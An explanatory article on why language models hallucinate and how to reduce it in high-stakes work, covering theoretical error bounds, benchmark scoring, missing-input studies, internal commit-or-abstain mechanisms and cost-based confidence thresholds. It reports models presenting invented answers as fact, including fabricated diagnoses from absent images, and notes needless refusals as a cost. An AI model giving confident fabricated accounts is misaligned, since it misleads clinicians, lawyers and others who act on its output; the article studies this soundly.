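# Reducing hallucination in language models used for high-stakes work, by means other than retrieval

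## Why a language model invents an answer when information is missing

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end, repeating this until the answer is complete. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Invention is expected in a short story, but people act on a discharge summary, a court filing or a load calculation as true. An invented dosage has the same grammar and assured tone as a correct one.

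In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular systems what the acronym PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund and its stock exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know" or asked where the acronym came from, as a reliable human assistant would have. Researchers call either of those replies abstention.

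Developers build language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, while an optimiser adjusts its parameters (usually billions of numbers) to give the actual next token a higher probability. This produces a base model, which can continue any document but has no settled way of answering questions. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using example conversations and rewards for responses that people or programs rate highly.

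In pretraining, a language model learns patterns only from fluent text, with no labels marking sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no algorithm, however advanced, could sort the photographs by the pet's birthday without making mistakes, because birthdays are essentially random.

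The theory also relies on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer to any particular question, just as a weather forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the yearly average chance of rain every day, even though her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

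### Generating a valid answer is harder than recognising one

Bad training data explains some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues wanted to show that clean data would not cure the rest. Their proof could not cover every language model, because some never make false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives the examples of a model that outputs "I don't know" to everything and one that recites random documents from an error-free library. Both predict text very poorly, so the proof has to depend on how well a model predicts text.

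Their device is a classification test. Take the set of all plausible texts and divide it into the valid ones, $V$, and the errors, $E$. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and let $\hat p$ be the distribution the model has learned. The model's error rate is

$$\mathrm{err} = \hat p(E),$$

the chance that a text sampled from the model is an error. Now toss a coin. On heads, draw a text from $p$, which will be valid. On tails, draw one uniformly at random from $E$. The "is it valid?" problem is to tell, from the text alone, which side came up. A language model can sit this test with no further training: label a text $x$ valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of labels that come out wrong. Then for any error-free $p$ and any model,

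$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above $1/|E|$. So $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces texts in $T$ and how often they occur in the training distribution.

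The proof considers the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. The first is to label an error as valid. That error appears in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The second is to label valid texts as errors. If those texts make up a share $q$ of the training distribution, they make up $q/2$ of the test. The model must then assign a total probability within $\delta$ of $q$ to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, since each has probability at most $1/|E|$. The remainder, at least $q - |V|/|E| - \delta$, falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

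For most questions of fact the two subtracted terms are small. A person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364. Pretraining drives $\delta$ down. If we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a common factor $s$ and renormalise, the slope of the training loss at $s=1$ has magnitude $\delta$. So whenever $\delta$ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible model that has finished training should have a small $\delta$. This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. It is consistent with OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and lost some of that calibration after reinforcement learning, the reward-driven part of post-training.

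The remaining term, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, depends on the subject. Spelling follows rules, so a good model can tell a misspelling from a word, and the bound then forces almost no errors. Where facts follow no pattern, no classifier does better than chance on cases missing from its training data, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ approaches one half and the minimum error rate approaches 1. The bound doesn't depend on the transformer architecture or on producing text one token at a time, so a different design that fitted the same text equally well would face the same bound.

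### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already tied hallucination to the facts that occur exactly once in the training data, and the later work adds prompts and abstention to their result. The setting is stylised. Every prompt $c$, say a request for a certain person's birthday, has one correct answer, drawn at random from a fixed list and independent of every other prompt. Learning a million birthdays is then no help with the next one. A singleton is a prompt that the training data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$, the number of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

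$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$.

Facts seen only once matter so much because their share of the data can be used to estimate how much remains unseen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a naturalist's log are of species that appear in it only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet in the log.

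The result holds even for a model that gets every singleton (a fact seen only once in training) right. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes a calibrated learner that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly among the possible answers for the rest. It makes errors only on people whose birthdays were not in its training data. The lower bound holds because training does not depend on the unseen answers, so they can be treated as if they were chosen after training, when no classifier could have learned them.

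Take birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates for each person, and $N = 10^8$ training examples. The second term is $2/364 \approx 0.0055$. For the third, $\ln 10^8 \approx 18.4$, so $(35 + 110.5)/10^4 \approx 0.0146$. The bound comes to

$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \;\approx\; 0.18 - \delta .$$

A well-calibrated base model will therefore give a wrong date to at least about 18% of birthday prompts, counting all such prompts, including any the model declines, and weighting them by how often they come up. The upper bound for the memorising learner is about 20.1%, so the estimate is tight at this scale. With less data the lower bound weakens quickly, falling to about 7.7% at a million examples and to zero at a hundred thousand. The popular claim that 20% singletons means 20% hallucination describes the limit for very large $N$. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments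 by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship.

The bound holds even when the training text is full of honest "I don't know"s, which may be its most surprising feature. A calibrated base model abstains on a question about as often as its training text does. But the people who wrote down those birthdays had the dates available, and the model answers about as often as they did without having that information.

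### What the bound leaves out

Country capitals appear often in the training data, so their singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once) is near zero. The bound therefore sets no meaningful minimum on the error rate, and models indeed seldom get capitals wrong. Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, but the singleton rate does not seem to explain them. Authors publicise their work, so a widely cited paper appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala concluded that pretraining gives no statistical reason to invent them, or to get arithmetic wrong.

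This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum on errors, but the theorem doesn't explain the error a lawyer is most likely to worry about. (It does cover errors about an obscure judgment that only one web page mentions.) Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, which statisticians call approximation error, in which a neural network stores titles less well than a database filled from the same training text. Counting letters is a cleaner example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counts reliably, so a better method can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply birthdays that were missing from the training data.

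In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues list further causes of error that the clean-data assumption sets aside. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text. They make mistakes on prompts unlike anything in training, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead. Some tasks, like decrypting a message without the key, require more computation than is feasible. The theory also defines errors by the prompt and response alone, so it doesn't cover the case where a user asks about "phones", means land lines, and gets an answer about mobiles.

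The largest limitation of the bounds is that they are informative only when the miscalibration term $\delta$ is small, which is a property of base models. Models given to clinicians have been post-trained, and post-training can break calibration. It could in principle teach the model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards the guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has probability $P$ of being right scores $P$ points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever $P$ is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday is right only one time in 365, but over thousands of such questions a model that guesses will score noticeably higher than one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such binary grading, abstaining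 is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting ignorance, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations, so even there an invented answer can outscore an admission of ignorance.

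SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows what the incentive does to a comparison of two OpenAI models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard sorted by accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5-mini got about 43% right and o4-mini about 21%. Scoring by accuracy also works against individual safety measures. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two disagreed. Wrong answers fell, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A team judged on accuracy would have to accept a lower score to ship that improvement. When the test stated a penalty for errors, the same check raised scores.

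It is debatable how much this explains. It is trivial to prove that guessing maximises a binary score, and it is plausible and widely believed that benchmark scores steer developers' choices of data and training methods. But the paper contains no experiment in which two models differ only in how their developers graded them, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers also train models to guess less. Gemma 2's developers report adding training examples of refusals to improve factual accuracy, and GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate is also a product of post-training. The incentive argument is most useful for explaining why guessing persists even though developers have ways to reduce it.

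### When the prompt is incomplete

In practice, information is at least as likely to be missing from the prompt as from the training data. For example, a referral letter omits the medication list, a calculation lacks one load, or a file fails to attach. The model may have all the general knowledge the task requires and still have no basis for an answer, and it tends to invent the missing premise, patient detail or file contents and carry on.

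The likely reason is again that the model predicts text. In most text that people write, a question comes with the materials needed to answer it, and an answer follows. An answer that looks complete is therefore a likelier continuation than a remark that a page is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that something similar happens in models that accept images, though they did not test the mechanism. During training, such a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and is rewarded for producing the right next tokens. If the wording of the question is usually enough to predict the answer, the easiest way to earn the reward is to ignore the image.

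One test used 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from radiology to street scenes, sent with no image attached and no other instructions. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of the sort that evaluators commonly use, most models did so between 90% and 100% of the time.

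The invented diagnoses also tended towards disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a non-existent brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, pathology slide or skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common single outcomes, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were all prominent. If a skin photograph failed to upload, the model could report a suspected cancer, and the user would see no error message. Asadi and colleagues call this a "mirage" rather than a hallucination because the model invents the input as well as the details. It is still a hallucination under the ordinary definition, which is an unsupported statement presented as fact.

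Accuracy tests do not catch invented answers. On six standard image and video benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with the pictures removed. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Mentioning the missing image changes how the model responds, so a developer who tests with that prompt will underestimate how well the model scores when the prompt doesn't mention it.

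For text, the closest equivalent is a clinical test of newer models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical chats, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Other language models then judged whether each reply acknowledged the gap or gave a confident, definitive answer. A separate part of the study took 100 questions from a medical licensing exam, removed the description of the patient, and added an option saying there was not enough information to answer. The table gives the share of confident answers in each condition.

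| Model | Message cut, GPT-5.5 as judge | Message cut, other companies' models as judges | Patient description removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 15% |

With the patient description in place, the same models answered 92% to 96% of the exam questions correctly, so the problem is not a lack of medical knowledge. The exam figures probably make the models look better than they are, since the instructions told the model that one option might say the information was insufficient. The conversation figures are also uncertain, because they come from only 50 items and the automatic deletion often failed to remove the necessary information. Of 33 distinct prompts that Afrasyab audited, 14 could still be answered after the deletion. Excluding these failures barely changed the judges'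 overall rate (21% against 24%), but using human judges made a large difference. On a sample of 50 replies, the four judging models approved of how the missing information was handled in 66% to 84% of cases, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved in 52%.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested language models on a transcript of a patient's speech about pain. Experiments had shown that the transcript carried no usable information about how bad the pain was. Under adversarial pressure to give a pain score anyway, only two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, invented one both robustly and confidently. Rewording the prompt could shift the other models' refusals, but when forced to give a score, they attached little confidence to it.

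These results range from over 60% to almost zero. The missing-image questions, which were put to models from 2025, assumed the image was there and gave no option to decline, while the exam questions explicitly gave one. Because the studies differ in both models and method, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from progress in the models and how much from the wording of the questions. The results do support the conclusion that a rate measured on one kind of missing information is a poor guide to the rate on another.

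*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a way to create such gaps deliberately. The method splits a problem into sentences, deletes one that contains a number and is not the question, and asks a language model whether the problem can still be solved. If it can't, the deleted sentence was an essential premise, and the remaining problem is an unanswerable question, meaning one that nobody can answer from what they know and the information given. The language model's check may be wrong, so a person should review the results before relying on them.

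### What happens inside the model

Experiments on small open models suggest that these models usually detect internally that information is missing, even when they invent an answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) process the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, many of which correspond to something a person can name. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. Some directions were active almost exclusively on known entities and others on unknown ones, across all four types. For example, LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine" activated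 the first kind, while a made-up player called Wilson Brown and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second.

These directions causally affect whether the model refuses or invents an answer. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the activity of the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused questions about a famous player. Erasing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. One way the unknown-entity direction has its effect is by suppressing certain attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions in the text. These heads would normally fetch an entity's attributes for the answer.

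The directions came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use. However, the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly over the whole test, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models. The intervention was also large, with an added signal about twice the size of the activity it was added to.

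Recognising a name is a narrow skill, and Ferrando and colleagues do not explain why a model answers even when it detects that information is missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this question in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten post-trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families and three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones were open questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that do not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

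The commit-abstain margin is measured before the model produces its first token. At the end of the prompt, every possible first token has a score. Some tokens typically open an abstention ("Unsure", "Insufficient"), and the rest open an answer. The margin is the highest score among the answer openers minus the highest score among the abstention openers, so a positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

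The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, averaged 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin on the wrong side of zero, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases unsupported commitment.

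In a transformer, each attention head and each feed-forward sublayer adds its output to a running total, so the margin can be split into contributions from individual components. To find the components that matter, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they applied a steady pressure to close all gates, and identified the components whose gates stayed open as promoting answering. In another they applied a pressure to open all gates, and identified the components whose gates stayed shut as promoting abstention. In the median model, about 5% of components fell into one of these groups. Those that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention are mostly in the last fifth of the network. By that point the margin is often too high for the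 later components to bring it below zero.

Interventions mostly support this picture. Moderately amplifying the abstention components cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but increased needless refusals, and amplifying them further never eliminated unsupported answers. Strongly amplifying the answering components nearly eliminated needless refusals, so the push towards answering is stronger. But removing the answering components mostly made the models answer more, when it should have made them more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that those components also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, so they do more than push towards answering.

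They then trained a small network to decide whether to answer or abstain, using the contributions of those few components. It made the right choice on 81.4% of test questions, 12.2 points better than the model's own margin, and needless refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Some of that gain may come from a better cut-off, because the small network's threshold was fitted to data and the margin's was fixed at zero. The AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, rose from 0.782 to 0.864, a solid improvement, though the network still makes many mistakes.

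The approach carried over to two models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, with an average gain of 6.3 points on question sets not used in training. All the results come from models of 3 to 35 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the approach works on the largest commercial systems. It also requires access to a model's internals, which a hospital renting a model over the internet will not normally have. The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to questions that can be answered.

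### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises the main attempts to prove that hallucination can never be eliminated. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and show that no model can learn all such functions. Banerjee and colleagues appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. Suzuki and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

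Karpowicz's theorem is about how a model combines the partial knowledge in its components. When a question makes those components compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet all four of these conditions at once: representing their knowledge truthfully, adding no confidence beyond what they supplied, keeping every relevant component contributing, and giving the best available answer. Karpowicz states in the current version that this result is conditional and that the excess confidence it identifies may accompany a correct answer, so the theorem does not prove that models must say false things.

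Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. Their system uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. They accept that, by their own theorem, such a system must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, and they describe hallucinations as "inevitable only for base models". As OpenAI puts it, a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

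The two sides are mostly proving different things. Nobody disputes that a model that has to answer every question will sometimes be wrong. Xu and colleagues' definition of hallucination includes this requirement, since it also counts "I don't know" as a mismatch with the true answer. Karpowicz's main example shows that the requirement has little value in serious work. A user asks about the outcome of trade talks between two countries, and the model has information about the talks but not the result. The model could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz objects that this reply may seem irritating and unsatisfying next to a confident fabrication, but a lawyer or a clinician would gladly accept it.

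A lookup table with a calculator is a limited counterexample, though, because it avoids error by answering almost nothing. It also never has to judge its own uncertainty, since every question is either in the table or not. A general model has to make that judgement from internal signals. Researchers have measured these signals only in small models, where they separate answerable from unanswerable questions well but far from perfectly. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and still got 21% of them wrong.

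## Deciding how much error a use can bear

Whether a model that gets a fifth of its answers wrong is safe to use depends on what people do with the answers. The sentence "The patient has no known drug allergies" does no harm in the script of a hospital drama, but if it is wrong in the summary of a real medical record, it could lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin to someone who is allergic to it. Wael Salloum, a cofounder of the clinical AI company Mendel, told the medical news site MDedge of cases in which a system wrote "no known drug allergies" for patients who had them.

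The script is a creative use, where people want invention or at least are not harmed by it. The summary is an operational use, where someone acts on the output as true. Operational uses differ widely in how much error they can tolerate. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented elevator capacity limit. The difference depends partly on how severe the harm is and partly on whether anyone can undo it. An operation on the wrong knee cannot be reversed, unlike a wrong appointment date, which someone can correct with a phone call.

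It also matters whether anyone will notice an error. A program that calls a non-existent function fails as soon as someone runs it, while a slightly wrong conversion factor can give plausible results for years. Unnoticed errors add up when a task is repeated many times. Someone who asks a model for one letter will probably read it before posting it. An office that sends 10,000 letters a month with an error in 1% of them sends 100 wrong letters a month, and probably nobody read them first.

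Much office work is both creative and operational. A report arguing for a flood barrier needs a strong opening, a clear order of argument and perhaps an original comparison, all of which a model can invent. It also needs the cost of the barrier, the number of homes at risk and a quotation from the engineer, which readers will take as true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that no single configuration of a model suits every task, since diagnosis and legal advice demand accuracy while fiction and brainstorming favour creativity. Parts of a single document can differ in the same way. The team can list the kinds of statement that readers will rely on, such as figures, names, dates, quotations and references, and hold only those to the operational standard. A lawyer may welcome a new argument from a model, for example, but courts have objected to precedents that a model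 made up.

A creative output can also be used in real work later. Errors in a brainstormed list of possible suppliers are harmless until someone pastes the list into a tender. Clearly labelling guesses helps because it avoids presenting them as fact.

### Whether reducing hallucination costs creativity

A team might accept hallucination in a drafting tool for fear that reducing it would make the model less creative. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected to find this loss of creativity. They applied three methods of reducing hallucination to open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, then had the models solve programming problems and write stories under a growing list of constraints. They measured convergent creativity (a correct or coherent result within the constraints) separately from divergent creativity (varied or unusual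 results).

Convergent creativity hardly changed. The effect on divergent creativity depended on the method:

- In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them and revises. This raised divergent creativity in most models, typically by 2% to 8% and by up to about 12.5% in the smallest.
- DoLa subtracts the predictions of an early layer of the network from those of the last layer, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late. This lowered divergent creativity slightly in most cases, by 8% at worst.
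- Retrieval made little difference, though the documents it fetched were often a poor match for the problems.

So methods meant to reduce hallucination don't always reduce divergent creativity. But the experiments measured it crudely. The programming score counts techniques that no human solution used, whether or not the program works, and the story score counts distinct sequences of words. The experiments also measured only creativity, so they don't show how much originality a team would give up for a given reduction in hallucination.

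The best evidence for a trade-off between creativity and accuracy comes from experiments on the internals of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) disabled one component at a time by replacing its output with its average. They picked the ten components in each model whose loss most reduced the creativity of its stories, then disabled each one while the model answered factual questions. For several components, this improved accuracy clearly more than disabling randomly chosen ones did. The team also measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between writing stories under an instruction to be unconventional and writing them under a plain instruction. Adding this difference to the model's activity made its stories more surprising and its trivia answers less accurate,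 and subtracting it did the reverse.

This shows cause and effect, which earlier work did not. However, the unconventional instruction ruled out the most obvious storyline, and the obvious answer to a trivia question is usually the right one. The result may therefore reflect a tendency to avoid the obvious, which is only one part of creativity.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing 79 models on the same 80 prompts. A program scored each response for invention that the prompt permitted and for claims that it did not support. For example, a repair improvised from the tools listed in the prompt counts as imagination, but one that needs an unlisted tool counts as hallucination. Of 189 correlations between a type of imagination and a type of hallucination, 23 passed the statistical tests, and 22 of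 those were negative. Models that wrote better stories within a given set of facts, for instance, also added fewer unsupported details. This is encouraging for mixed tasks like the flood report.

The scoring contributes to this result, because two of the three versions of the imagination score count only invention that passes a check against the prompt. Human ratings of the same kind of output gave a much weaker overall correlation, −0.14 compared with the program's −0.41 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Controlling for general capability shrank the program's correlation to −0.09.

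The two findings are compatible because one is about differences between models and the other is about changes within a single model. A team choosing between models need not assume that the more accurate one is less imaginative. Suppressing invention within a given model may make its output less original, but that doesn't matter in a discharge summary.

Some researchers even defend hallucination as useful. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe molecules from their chemical notation. The descriptions were mostly inaccurate. The researchers then added them to prompts asking whether a molecule had some property, such as toxicity. With descriptions written by a Llama model, the average AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.58, which is slightly better. In the main results, factual descriptions from the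 PubChem database beat the model-written ones for six of the seven models. The exception, Falcon3-Mamba-7B, reached only 0.54 with model-written descriptions.

Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, makes a more defensible case. One model speculates freely, and others use web searches to criticise its ideas, then filter the criticism and grade what survives. Across 180 runs on desalination and parliamentary deadlock, asking a model directly was among the weakest approaches on most measures. But the full system did not generally beat a model that simply revised its own draft. The ideas' feasibility was also graded by a language model. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that speculation is valuable only when grounding and evaluation constrain it. This confines speculation to a stage before anyone acts on the result.

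### From costs to a confidence threshold

For an operational use, a team can express its tolerance for error as a number. Suppose a right answer is worth $b$, a wrong one costs $c$, and abstention is worth nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worth on average

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c .$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when $p > c/(b+c)$. Now let $L = c/b$ be the error penalty, the cost of a wrong answer in units of the benefit of a right one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $b$ gives the confidence threshold

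$$t = \frac{L}{1+L} .$$

If errors do no harm, $t$ is 0 and the model should always guess. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, $t$ is 0.5, and if it does nine times as much, $t$ is 0.9.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers changes how OpenAI's models compare on SimpleQA. With $L = 1$, each wrong answer cancels a right one, so GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. This puts GPT-5-mini far ahead, but a system that declined every question would score zero and beat both.

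Suppose a firm uses a model to answer technical queries from its staff. A right answer saves £10 of an engineer's time. If the model abstains, the query goes to the engineer as before, so the firm gains nothing. An undetected error costs £990 on average. Then $L = 99$ and $t = 0.99$. At that confidence, the expected gain of $0.99 \times £10 = £9.90$ equals the expected loss of $0.01 \times £990$.

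Now suppose that later checks catch 90% of errors, and that each caught error costs £10 to put right. The expected cost of an error falls to

$$0.9 \times £10 + 0.1 \times £990 = £108 ,$$

so $L = 10.8$ and $t = 10.8/11.8 \approx 0.92$. The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates.

| Errors caught | Expected cost of an error | $L$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £990 | 99 | 0.99 |
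| 50% | £500 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 90% | £108 | 10.8 | 0.92 |
| 99% | £19.80 | 1.98 | 0.66 |

Catching half the errors barely lowers the threshold, and a check lowers it substantially only if it catches nearly all of them. Checking also takes time on answers that turn out to be right. If it costs £1 per answer, the threshold at 90% detection rises slightly, to $109/118 \approx 0.924$. At £10 per answer, even a model that was always right would only break even.

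Declining to answer can also cost money. If the engineer is away and each declined query costs £90 in delay, the model should answer whenever $10p - 990(1-p) > -90$. Without any checks, that lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90. In an emergency, declining could be more dangerous than answering.

The threshold applies to each answer separately. A model that is right 99% of the time overall may still answer some questions with 60% confidence, and in this example it should decline those. The rule assumes that the model's stated confidence is calibrated, which is often false, so in practice a team has to fit the cut-off to data.

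Giving more answers doesn't change the threshold, but it raises the total at stake. If the model gives 100,000 answers, each with exactly a 99% chance of being right, the firm can expect £990,000 of benefit and 1,000 errors that cost £990,000 in total. The expected value is zero, but if the firm keeps the savings and its customers bear the errors, the savings don't compensate the people harmed.

### Why severity counts as well as frequency

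The £990 in the example was an average, and real errors range from trivial to dangerous. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, mostly mock ones, in 18 experiments of 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for statements the transcript did not support, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

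| | Sentences reviewed | Errors | Rate | Judged major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

A hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. The rate of 1.47% of sentences sounds safer than it is, since the 450 notes contained 84 major hallucinations, about one for every five notes. Fabrication was the most common type, but the clinicians worried most about the 30% of hallucinations that denied something said in the consultation. These appeared mostly in the plan section, which sets out next steps for colleagues and patients. Someone who reads only the note cannot tell that the denial is false.

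However, omissions were so numerous that they still made up 77% of all major errors. A team that measured only hallucinations would miss most of these errors.

Two of the prompts show how this affects a decision. One produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. Another, which had the model fill in fixed fields, produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first looks better on major hallucinations alone, but the second made far fewer major errors in total, 2 compared with 11. These counts are small, so the ranking could change with more data. The difference was larger when the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, which sounds like a cautious step. That prompt produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for a structured prompt that skipped the step.

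Asgari and colleagues then graded the major errors by combining the severity of the harm with its likelihood, a method from medical device certification. Harm has five grades, from "minor", such as brief inconvenience to one patient, to "catastrophic", such as the deaths of several. Likelihood also has five, from "very low" for errors in under 1% of notes to "very high" for errors in over 90%. The lowest likelihood grade is too coarse for a busy service, because a hospital that writes 1,000 notes a day could have a "very low" error nine times a day. A sample of 25 notes is also far too small to show that a rate is below 1%.

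The study has two other limits: it tested one model, which is now several generations old, and its authors worked for Tortus AI, which was developing a note-writing product. The absolute error rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between common errors and serious ones does not depend on the model. When clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, their notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. A fair decision requires comparing the model with the people who would otherwise do the work, and grading the errors of both by seriousness.

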